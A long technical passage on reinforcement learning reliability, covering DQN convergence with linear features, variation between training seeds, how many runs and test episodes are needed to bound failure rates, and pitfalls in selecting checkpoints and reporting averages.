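Each time the program refreshes the target network, the distance to W* is then multiplied by at most γ + c(1 − γ), where c reflects the overall level of ε and cannot exceed (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.99, so the distance halves within about 69 refreshes. A higher level of ε allows a start farther from W* but slows convergence. The remaining error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the buffer size, so four times as many transitions halve it. The bound on this error also contains 1/(1 − γ)², which makes it 100 times larger for γ = 0.99 than for γ = 0.9.

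This theorem is consistent with the examples of failure. It shows that the optimal weights attract nearby weights if the data are good enough. This also happens in the three-run example, where the optimal landmark is stable. But the theorem does not guarantee that a run will start near enough to be attracted. Even a run that starts with the optimal greedy policy may be too far away, because weights far from W* can produce the same policy. The three-run example also used a constant ε and a tiny buffer, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions.

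The paper's reviewers objected that the condition on the starting weights was demanding and that the schedule for ε depends on a distance the agent has no access to. Zhang and colleagues replied that some condition on the starting weights is standard in the theory of deep networks, whose losses have many local minima. In the schedule, they replaced the unknown distance with calculated bounds. Those bounds still depend on the initial distance to W*, which an engineer does not know, so nobody can check before training that the guarantee applies to a particular run.

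They also tested the theory's predictions on the Atari game Pong with Double DQN. As the replay buffer grew from 400 to 2,500 transitions, the gap between the agent's score and the maximum of 21 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the buffer size, averaged over ten runs per setting. With ε fixed at 0, the agent learned fastest at first but ended with the lowest and least stable score. Lowering ε gradually from 1 to 0.01 gave the best result. These trends match the theory, but the experiment covers only one fairly easy game, and the trends could have other causes, such as larger buffers keeping rare transitions for longer.

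### From linear features to deep networks

Parts of the linear analysis carry over to deep networks. Each setting of the weights still has one greedy policy, so the space of weights divides into regions, and the average update can jump at a border because the data change there. But inside a region the update is no longer a linear function of the weights. A region may have several stopping points or none, and the features change during training. Nobody can calculate a table of such points for a network with millions of weights.

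A larger network might reduce the problem by separating states that a smaller one cannot tell apart. If it could adjust every state's value independently, it would behave like a table and the traps would disappear. But it would then have to learn about every state separately, which is impossible in a task like an Atari game. The three-run example also shows that being able to represent the optimal values is not enough.

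The linear results show that plentiful exploration and stable weights do not guarantee a good policy, even with a very simple approximator. They do not show that a typical deep network settles on a poor policy, and DQNs have learned good policies for many games. Measuring how often a given training procedure fails requires [repeated runs](#).

An engineer who has a better checkpoint, perhaps from another seed, can test whether training tends to return the policy to a poor plateau. They fill the replay buffer with ε-greedy data from that checkpoint, then continue training from it several times with the exploration rate at its minimum. If these runs keep returning to the old plateau, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of experience with the better policy. Comparing greedy actions in a fixed set of states across many late checkpoints can also reveal a run that keeps returning to the same two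 policies.

If deep Q-networks behave as the linear theory predicts, changing the buffer size or learning rate may lead a run to a different end point but does not remove the poor one. Changing the network's inputs or structure, the exploration rate or the discount factor could remove it. Any of those changes could also create a new poor end point, so the engineer has to test the resulting policy as if it came from a new procedure.

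## What repeated training runs reveal

A training procedure that can end at a poor policy might do so in half of its runs or in one run out of a thousand. Theory can rarely predict how often this will happen for a deep network, so the engineer has to repeat the training from different seeds and check the resulting policies. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the training procedure to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one animal, and no researcher would describe a subspecies after watching a single rat in a maze.

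### The spread of a thousand runs

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQNs with identical settings but different seeds on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After 100,000 steps, most agents earned a return of about −450, while a smaller group earned about −250, which is better because the agent loses a point at every step. You can't tell from the mean, about −425, that there were two groups. (If every run had ended at exactly −450 or −250, that mean would put one run in eight in the better group.) Someone who trains once on this task will probably get a −450 agent, but they could get a −250 agent and greatly overestimate how well their settings work.

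The unusual runs on Mountain Car are the good ones. But on PuddleWorld, where the agent crosses a field and loses reward for stepping in puddles, about 5% of the DQN runs ended with very low returns, far below the rest.

The failures in other tasks were stranger. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space and collected penalties until the time limit ended the episode. In Cliff World, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic runs like these in nearly every environment they tried, even though researchers expect a DQN to handle such simple tasks.

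A short time limit can hide failed training runs. EQRC, another method that learns action values, appeared to perform better and far more consistently on Mountain Car when episodes stopped after 200 steps than when they could last 10,000. Under the short limit, an agent that never reaches the goal loses 200 points, barely more than the 190 lost by an agent that reaches it in 190 steps.

Part of the spread comes from the different data that each agent collects, but runs also differ when the data are the same. In 2019, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes found in their work on safe policy improvement (SPIBB) that DQNs trained on the same fixed set of recorded transitions still varied in performance from seed to seed.

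### How many runs it takes to see a bad one

A run is bad here if its final policy falls below a standard the engineer set beforehand. If each run has probability q of being bad and the runs are independent, the probability that all n are good is (1 − q)^n. On PuddleWorld, q is about 5%, so ten runs would all be good about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Patterson and colleagues show such a sample, in which ten good runs made the DQN look better and more consistent than it was.

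To see at least one bad run with 95% probability, the engineer needs (1 − q)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Share of bad runs, q | Chance that 5 runs miss them | Chance that 10 runs miss them | Runs needed to see one with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
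| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

For small q, the answer is close to 3/q, so a problem that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to find.

If none of n runs is bad, the engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates q above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 45% after five good runs, so a procedure that fails almost half the time could still produce five good runs in a row. The limit falls to 26% after ten good runs and 5% after 59.

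These numbers hold only if the engineer counts every run, including those that crashed or seemed odd enough to restart. They also apply only to detecting at least one bad run. Estimating q takes more runs, because 59 runs at q = 5% would contain about three bad ones on average, but one or six would not be unusual.

### Intervals for the mean and for the runs

Most papers on reinforcement learning draw a shaded band around the learning curve, and it is usually a confidence interval for the mean. With n runs, mean M and standard deviation s, the common version is

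M ± t × s/√n,

where t depends on n and on the confidence level. For 95% confidence, t is 4.303 with three runs, 2.262 with ten and 1.962 with a thousand. The formula assumes that the results are roughly bell-shaped.

The ten DQN seeds in the three-user wireless task had a mean data rate of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 2.05 to 3.39, and both the worst seed (0.62) and the best (3.70) fall outside it. With 1,000 runs and the same spread, the interval would shrink to 2.66 to 2.78, but the next run could still end at 0.62.

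A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain a chosen share of individual training runs, say 90%, with a chosen level of confidence, say 95%. The calculation starts from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed runs and widens that range to allow for the limited sample. As the number of runs grows, the interval settles at the true range of the middle 90% of runs.

Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the engineer needs at least 46 runs to compute an interval that covers 90% of possible training runs with 95% confidence. With 46 runs, that interval must stretch from the worst run to the best. The same is true with 50 runs, the number Patterson and colleagues used for their Mountain Car plots.

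For safety, usually only the lower end matters. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all runs would do as well as or better than the worst of 59 runs. The 59 in the table comes from the same calculation. The ten wireless seeds support a weaker claim at the same confidence, that at least 74% of runs would reach 0.62.

Confidence intervals can also miss the true mean. In the PuddleWorld sample of ten good runs, four intervals calculated in different ways all missed it, based on the value Patterson and colleagues estimated from 250 runs. One common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed runs and measures how much their means vary, so if no observed run is bad, no new sample can contain a bad run. A more cautious method, the Bernstein interval, included the true mean but covered most of the possible range. Telling the DQN apart from another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs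 with Bernstein intervals and 30 with the bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough on PuddleWorld to show the spread and about 30 to estimate the mean. Those numbers may be a little too low in general. If 5% of runs are bad, there is a 36% chance of seeing none of them in 20 runs and a 21% chance in 30.

An average learning curve can be smooth even when each agent behaves erratically. In one set of 50 training runs, the return of the run with the median score fluctuated much more than the mean return across all 50.

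### Should the worst runs count?

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for comparisons based on few runs. It drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so one extreme run cannot dominate the comparison.

Suppose 15 of 20 runs return 100 and the other five return −500. The mean is −50. The interquartile mean drops the five lowest and five highest runs, so it is 100, the same as if no run had failed.

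Patterson and colleagues object to this use of the interquartile mean. They point out that researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform poorly, but do so because they know of genes that impair performance on particular tasks. Nobody has a comparable reason to exclude a DQN that jumps off a cliff. They do accept the measure for averaging across many games, where trivial and nearly impossible games would otherwise distort the result, and report that its inventors intended it for that purpose.

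People disagree about the interquartile mean mostly because they use it for different purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether one algorithm typically beats another can reasonably ignore a few extreme runs, as long as the paper mentions them. An engineer who will retrain at every new site most needs to know about those runs, but the interquartile mean excludes them if they make up less than a quarter of the total, and extra training won't change that.

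### Separating bad runs from noisy tests

A low score can mean that a run produced a poor policy or that a good policy had an unlucky test. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the two effects separately in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent sees only the cells in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. The study trained two types of network, one with a memory and one without, using 30 seeds for each. It tested every final network on 64 maps, then repeated each test three times with the weights fixed. The agents learned with A2C and sampled their actions from learned probabilities, so the same network could succeed on a map in one test and fail on it in the next.

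For n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests per map, the variance of the average score is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map/n_m.

The first term is the real difference between runs. The second covers maps that are harder for some runs than for others, and the third is chance variation in testing. The last term reflects maps that are hard for every run, and it matters only for claims about maps outside the test set.

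For the network without a memory, the estimates were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0184 for seeds and maps combined, and 0.1313 for noise. The variance of one run's score on the 64 test maps is then

0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0055,

which is a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. Noise accounts for 37% of the variance. Testing each network ten times would nearly eliminate the noise, yet the standard deviation would only fall to 6.1 points, because most of the spread comes from real differences between the trained networks. Only more runs can reduce its effect on the average.

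The proportions were very different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task, which Reveron-Fonseca defined as scoring at least 75% on two successive tests during training. Noise made up 76% of the variation in this verdict for the network with a memory, and repeating the tests on the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between the two networks would require 11 seeds per network when comparing success rates and 93 when comparing verdicts.

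A count of bad runs is only as reliable as the test used to judge each run. Suppose the standard is a 75% success rate and a policy's true success rate is 80%. In a test of 64 episodes, the policy would fall below the standard about one time in eight, and its run would be wrongly counted as bad. With 1,000 episodes, this would almost never happen.

A precise test of one training run does not show whether other runs of the same procedure would give the same result. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide when an assistant should join a conversation. They measured how much the model's decision depended on its written reasoning, compared with neutral filler text of the same length. Three runs of the same training with different random seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.02), but one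 had the opposite sign from the other two. Testing a single run on more conversations would have made its estimate more precise but would not have revealed this disagreement.

### What researchers do in practice

As Reveron-Fonseca recounts, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning results can change with the seed and with details of the program, and Colas and colleagues then calculated how many seeds a comparison needs.

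Many papers still don't address variation between training runs, at least in computer security. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to tasks such as detecting intrusions and defending networks. Of these, 38 discussed neither multiple training runs nor variance, and another six covered the topic only in part. In addition, 28 papers gave no evidence that the policy had converged before training stopped. Two reviewers judged each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

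Even the 19 papers that met the convergence criterion may have shown only that reward reached a plateau. McFadden and colleagues count a policy as converged if it has become stable, even at a suboptimal level, and they recommend a levelled-off reward curve as evidence.

One study trained 20 PPO agents with each of four settings to defend a simulated computer network. After 500,000 steps, a lucky agent from one setting would have made that setting look like the second-best choice, although the average for that setting was lower. When training ended at 2.5 million steps, two of the settings had levelled off and two were still improving.

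McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Among the useful statistics, they list conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst results. If 19 of 20 runs return 100 and one returns −500, the average of the worst tenth is −200, while the interquartile mean is still 100.

The benchmark study Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offers some support for stopping at five. They trained eight methods, mostly relatives of PPO, from 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. They then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval for the mean would have been with fewer seeds. The table compares their results with the chance of finding a bad run:

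| Runs | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean | Chance of seeing a bad run if q = 5% | Chance if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 22% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 5% to 30%, depending on the task | 40% | 89% |

After five seeds, each further seed made the estimated mean only slightly more precise on most tasks. But the chance of finding a rare bad run is still low at five seeds and rises with each one added, so an engineer who stops there because the mean has settled will probably miss such a run.

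The study also shows that a small sample can make results look more settled than they are. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results that the next 17 didn't match. On the hardest tasks, the interval stayed near 30% because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful, and those failures are the runs an engineer would most want to count.

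The usual objection to training dozens of times is that it takes too long, but that depends on the task. In the fast simulator of Tomilin and colleagues, a PPO run of 500 million steps on a simple robot arm took 13 minutes on one GPU, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours. With a slow simulator or a physical robot, 59 runs may not be feasible. The engineer can still do fewer runs and report how large the share of bad runs could be, given the number completed.

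### If one policy is deployed, why train others?

There is a strong argument that the other runs don't matter. Once training has stopped, a policy's behaviour depends on its own weights and its environment. If 5% of PuddleWorld runs are bad, a particular network is either good or bad, and 58 further runs won't change which it is. A few test episodes would expose a DQN that jumps off a cliff every time. An engineer could spend the computing time testing the network that will be used instead.

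This argument is right about failures that a test is sure to catch. It is weaker when the test can miss something. Suppose a set of tests catches 80% of the policies with a certain dangerous fault and never rejects a sound policy. If 5% of runs have the fault, a policy that passes still has it with probability

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 1%.

If half of all runs have the fault, the same pass leaves a probability of

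0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

The policy and its test result are the same in both cases. The other runs matter because they show how common the fault was before anyone tested this policy. As the tests improve, this information matters less, and with a perfect test it would not matter at all.

Other runs can also show what to test for. An engineer who has seen one Lunar Lander agent fly away can check whether the chosen network comes close to doing the same from unusual starting positions, which they would have had no reason to do after a single successful run.

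Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that differences between runs also make it hard to debug, adjust rewards or validate safety during development, because an apparent improvement may be due to chance. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty for collisions, retrains once and sees fewer collisions. The drop may be due to the penalty or to a better seed. If the engineer keeps the penalty because of that one run, the collisions could return at the next retraining.

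Training several networks and deploying the best one is a sensible use of extra runs, but the best network's test score tends to overstate its performance. In the XLand-MiniGrid study, the standard deviation from test noise alone was about 4.5 percentage points for a single score of the network without a memory. If ten such networks were equally good, the best score among them would be about 7 points too high on average. The engineer should test the chosen network again on new episodes and report only the new result.

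Someone who will deploy one network, never retrain it, and can test it thoroughly in realistic conditions has little need for further training runs. Anyone who expects to retrain, or whose tests leave out important situations, should use further runs to estimate how often training goes wrong. In either case, good results from other seeds cannot replace tests of the deployed network, which may still perform badly.

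### Where a few runs, or one, may be enough

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models, defends using a single seed under certain conditions. Its example is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The average number of accepted words varied little between prompts and barely changed with the amount of randomness in the output, so Verma could estimate the uncertainty at about two percentage points without a second seed.

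A single training run can be enough when it contains many separate measurements of the quantity in question. The same reasoning applies to the failure rate of a fixed policy, which an engineer can measure over many episodes. But Verma rejects single seeds as evidence for small accuracy gains from training and for any claim that a method is stable across runs, since stability concerns how much runs differ. In the book, Verma also retracts an earlier claim, based on one seed, that storing a model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 did not reduce quality.

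Sometimes repeated runs agree closely. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learn from answers written by a slightly outdated copy of themselves, which can make training collapse. They updated the copy every 32 training updates and ran three seeds at each of four learning rates. All three runs at a given learning rate collapsed after the same number of updates, which was 32, 64, 160 or 320 depending on the rate.

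Song and colleagues recorded collapses only in steps of 32 updates, so that agreement is less exact than it sounds. It is still good evidence that the learning rate largely determines when these runs collapse. A few runs are enough to find an effect that appears in nearly every run, and the team used one seed per setting for most of their experiments. But if a collapse happens in only one run in twenty, three runs would miss it 86% of the time.

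Close agreement can also be bad news, as in the linear example where every run ended at the worst policy.

### Training runs to behave alike

Hussing and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between runs directly. Their method, called QED, is for agents that choose actions at random and prefer those with higher estimated values. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(Q(s,a)/α),

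where α, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.8, while another run values them at 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 0.05, the first run picks the first action 98% of the time and the second run picks it 2% of the time. At α = 0.4, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the two runs behave much more alike.

They proved a general version of this for a finite set of actions. If the largest difference between the two runs' values in a state is d, and both runs use a temperature of at least d/κ for a chosen number κ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

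A single run has no access to the values learned in other runs, so QED trains two value networks within the same run and uses their disagreement as a stand-in for disagreement between runs. The temperature is high where the two networks disagree and falls as their disagreement shrinks.

Hussing and colleagues added QED to two existing methods and tested it on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The divergence between runs fell about a hundredfold. In one task with a running robot, three runs without QED began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three runs with QED all began with the same wide jump. At the strictest setting, average performance fell by roughly 5% with one method and by more than 10% with the other.

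Similar behaviour did not always bring similar returns. The spread in returns fell by up to 50% with MAD-SAC, which has extra safeguards against errors in the value estimates. It did not fall with a version of the more common SAC, because a few runs became unstable and failed to learn. The 50% figure is for the interval around an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, so it can't show whether the worst runs improved.

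A greedy DQN has no temperature to adjust. In the example with two actions, the two runs would always choose differently, however small the gap between the actions' values. QED would need a policy that keeps some randomness, or a different mechanism.

Even if every training run produced the same policy, that policy could be unsafe. Hussing and colleagues note that a procedure could satisfy their measure by always producing the same constant policy, so they also require high return. Policies with high return can still share a fault. For example, all the QED robots could begin with the same wide jump and sometimes fall because of it.

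When training runs produce similar policies, a fault found in one is probably present in the others, and a correction that works once is more likely to work again. This helps an engineer who retrains often. But when the policies are nearly identical, testing ten of them uncovers few faults that testing one would not, so finding the remaining faults depends on how thoroughly the engineer tests a single policy.

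## What testing one fixed policy can establish

An engineer can stop training a chosen checkpoint, run it for many episodes and count the failures. This gives an estimate of its failure rate, the probability of a catastrophic episode under stated conditions. Even thousands of episodes without a failure cannot prove that this rate is zero, but they can put an upper limit on it.

### Setting up the test

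The engineer switches learning off so that every episode tests the same network. The policy chooses actions as it will in use, which for a DQN usually means greedily. Each episode starts from newly drawn conditions that match those expected in use. The engineer writes down what counts as a failure before seeing any results, and counts every episode, including those that crash or run out of time.

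The definition of failure can decide the verdict. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tested simulated robots controlled by PPO and by TRPO, a related method. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its safety violations added up to more than a set budget. They trained one network per method and ran each for 10,000 episodes. These are the results for a robot called Ant:

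| Policy | Task not completed | Safety budget exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| PPO with safety constraint | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| TRPO with safety constraint | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The last three policies look almost equally good when judged only on task completion. But a robot could pass a test of safety alone without completing the task, because it would never exceed its budget if it ended every episode immediately.

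The verdict also depends on the size of the budget. On a navigation task with small disturbances, the upper limit on one policy's failure rate averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. The standard was 5%, so an engineer who chose the budget after seeing these figures could make the policy pass or fail.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) scored 1,340 episodes of a physical robot arm by hand and later checked the scores against joint and camera recordings. The scores disagreed with the recordings in 27 episodes (2%), and correcting them reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. Errors at that rate hardly matter when measuring a success rate of 35%, but they would far outnumber the real failures of a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes.

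### A test with no failures

The earlier calculation for bad training runs also works for test episodes. If n independent episodes are all clean, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
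|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs 2,995 episodes without a failure. At one minute per episode, that takes about 50 hours. Testing for a rate below one in a million would take more than five years, which is one reason engineers also search for failures deliberately.

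Drug regulators use the same approximation, the "rule of three", according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If nobody in a trial of 300 patients has a certain side effect, its risk could still be as high as 1%. The rule also works for subgroups of test episodes. If only 60 of 3,000 clean episodes had a strong wind, the failure rate in strong wind could still be as high as about 5%.

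The 95% describes the test, not the policy. It means that a policy whose failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing. To work out how likely a particular policy is to keep working, the engineer has to assume something about its failure rate before the test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and assumed that every failure rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, after n clean episodes the next m are also clean with probability

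(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean episodes, the policy has a 75% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000. The assumption behind these figures is probably too pessimistic for a policy that already worked well during development. Still, if an operator runs thousands of episodes a day, a clean test of 3,000 does not rule out a failure in the first week.

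### After a failure

If one of 3,000 episodes fails, the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The calculation now has to include the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

Each further failure adds another term. The table shows how many episodes the engineer needs in total for each target and confidence level. The first column of results comes from GS and colleagues, and the last comes from Littlewood and Wright.

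| Failures seen | Below 5%, with 90% confidence | Below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | Below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 77 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 105 | 6,294 | 8,403 |
| 3 | 132 | 7,752 | 10,042 |

A policy whose true failure rate is only slightly below the target takes many episodes to approve. For example, a test with 100 failures needs 2,275 episodes to support a limit of 5%, even though the observed failure rate is then only 4.4%.

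The engineer should fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 episodes but, after a single failure, decide to continue to 4,742 and accept the policy if no more failures occur. Both lengths are in the table, but a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 episodes now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass at either length.

Repeating the whole test after a failure is worse because, as Littlewood and Wright point out, any system will eventually pass if it can retake the same test often enough. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 51% chance of completing at least one of 14 tests of 2,995 episodes without a failure.

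In safety-critical work, a failure usually leads to a repair and another test. Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that uses the earlier results to set the length of that test. For 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the first test requires 4,602 demands without a failure, under their assumption about prior failure rates. If the first failure occurs on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete 5,635 more without failing. If it occurs on demand 4,602, another 2,033 are enough, because the longer run without failures is also evidence of reliability.

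That credit is hard to justify for a DQN. The rule assumes that a repair introduces no new faults, but retraining a network changes its values in many states at once, so clean episodes from the old network are weak evidence about the new one. An early failure is still a warning, because the same training procedure produced both networks. A cautious engineer could use the longer retest after an early failure but never make a retest shorter than the original test.

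### Why a good average can hide a rare disaster

In the earlier example, where a clean episode returns 100 and a fatal one returns −500, a policy that fails fatally in 1 of every 1,000 episodes has an average return of 99.4. A slightly less efficient policy that never fails might average 99, so ranking by average return would put the more dangerous policy first.

In GS and colleagues' navigation task, too, the policy with the higher average reward failed more often. With slight noise in the robot's actions, the ordinary PPO policy earned an average reward of 26.5 and failed in 10.9% of episodes, while the TRPO policy with a safety constraint earned 21.7 and failed in 3.1%.

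An average is also harder to guarantee than a failure rate. If returns lie between a and b, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives this 95% lower limit for the true average, where M is the measured average:

M − (b − a) √(ln 20 / 2n).

If returns can fall anywhere between −500 and 100, 3,000 episodes that all return 100 guarantee only that the policy's true average is at least 86.6. If the only possible returns are −500 and 100, counting failures in the same data raises that lower limit to 99.4. GS and colleagues had 10,000 episodes per setting, but their lower limit for the policy that averaged 21.7 was still −278 because the formula had to allow for a very wide range of returns.

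### When episodes are not independent evidence

In all these formulas, n is the number of independent episodes. Greedy episodes from a single start in a deterministic simulator are identical, so n is 1 however many are run, and a thousand episodes without a failure give an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. If the engineer draws 20 starting states at random and runs each 50 times without a failure, n is 20 and the limit is 14%.

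Episodes can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. A simulator may carry over the wind from one episode to the next, and a robot's battery drains during testing. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and drew a new starting state and new noise each time. Littlewood and Wright could more easily treat reactor demands as independent, because they are far apart and the system restarts after each shutdown.

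Physical tests run on the same day share weather, lighting and wear. Suppose a delivery robot completes 100 episodes without a failure on each of 30 randomly chosen days, but its camera fails whenever the sun is low and the road is wet. The test contains 3,000 episodes but only 30 days, so the share of days with those conditions could still be almost 10%. Running more episodes on the same days would not lower that limit.

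### The same policy can score differently

Even a fixed policy can have widely varying scores. An early demonstration came from Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*. They trained A2C, PPO and a third method, ACKTR, from ten seeds on each of five Atari games, then recorded 100 games from every trained agent. (They left out DQN because it took too long to train.)

Some agents rarely scored close to their average. The A2C agents on Q*bert had two common ranges of scores, and their mean of 2,425 fell between them, among their least common scores. On Breakout, one set of agents had a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, but their individual scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of individual scores was about 100.

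Clary and colleagues also found sets of agents, trained from different seeds, that all had similar spreads of scores. If each agent plays only a few games, this variation from game to game could look like a difference between training runs. The spread may be smaller for a greedy DQN because A2C agents usually sample their actions, but a DQN's scores still vary if its starting conditions or environment do.

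In a more recent example, Cowling trained four kinds of policy for the robot arm to copy human demonstrations of picking up a green ball and putting it in a basket. Each test consisted of ten attempts, one from each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. In twelve cases, Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice. The two scores differed by an average of 2.0 successes out of ten, and one checkpoint scored 7 out of 10 and then, six days later, 2 out of 10. Of the 120 paired attempts, 40 had a different outcome the second time. If each attempt had succeeded at random, with a probability equal to the average success rate of the two tests, about 44 would have changed.

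When two policies get ten attempts each, their scores have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the policies were equally good, a difference as large as 2 against 8 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. These policies are not DQNs, but the same arithmetic applies to any test of ten pass-or-fail episodes.

Using the same ten arrangements for every policy makes comparisons fairer, but running those ten a hundred times would show very little about how a policy would perform on a different arrangement.

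### Choosing the best checkpoint

The best test score among several networks, or among checkpoints from one run, tends to be too high. Suppose the engineer tests 50 equally good checkpoints on 10 episodes each, and the returns have a standard deviation of 100. The average of ten returns then has a standard deviation of 100/√10, or 31.6. If these averages follow a bell-shaped distribution, the highest of the 50 is typically 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, so that checkpoint looks about 71 points better than it is.

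| Equally good checkpoints | Overestimate with 10 episodes each | Overestimate with 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 6 |
| 10 | 49 | 15 |
| 50 | 71 | 22 |
| 200 | 87 | 27 |

Patterson and colleagues note that someone can report higher and higher performance just by trying more candidates. Testing each candidate more thoroughly reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Choosing a checkpoint by its best single episode is even more misleading, since it favours erratic policies, as Clary and colleagues warn. If one checkpoint always returns 100 and another averages 90 with a standard deviation of 60, the second will probably have the higher top score over ten episodes, at around 180.

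Clean safety records have the same problem. If 50 checkpoints each fail in 5% of episodes and the engineer tests each one for 100 episodes, there is a 26% chance that at least one will have no failures. Applying the zero-failure formula to that checkpoint gives an upper limit of 3%, below its true failure rate.

The remedy is a fresh test of the winner, as with networks from different seeds. Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage procedure for choosing training settings, but warn that it discards the data from the first stage and may not select the best candidate. The second drawback matters less to an engineer, who needs accurate figures for the policy that will be used, even if a slightly better one exists.

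If the chosen checkpoint fails its fresh test, the engineer may want to try the runner-up, but each additional test gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among all planned attempts. With five candidates, each gets 1%, so each needs 4,603 clean episodes instead of 2,995. Cowling avoided selection by always testing the last checkpoint of a run, but may have missed better ones from earlier in training.

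### Conditions that the test rarely included

An upper limit on the failure rate applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out what happens when that mixture changes in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which gives a limit just below 1 in 1,000. One rare kind accounts for only six of the tests.

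After six tests without a failure, the failure rate for that kind of demand could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, at 95% confidence. This hardly matters while such demands make up 0.2% of the total. If their share rises to 10.2%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.39 × 0.102, or 4%. That limit is 40 times the original one, although neither the system nor its test results have changed.

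A fairly small number of extra tests of rare conditions can lower the worst-case limit. Bishop and Povyakalo calculated that 300 more clean tests of the rare kind would reduce it to about 2.2 in 1,000, assuming that any one kind could become more common by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests of every kind, 1,500 in all, would preserve the original limit. For a warehouse robot, this could mean testing wet floors and crowded aisles far more often than they occur in normal use.

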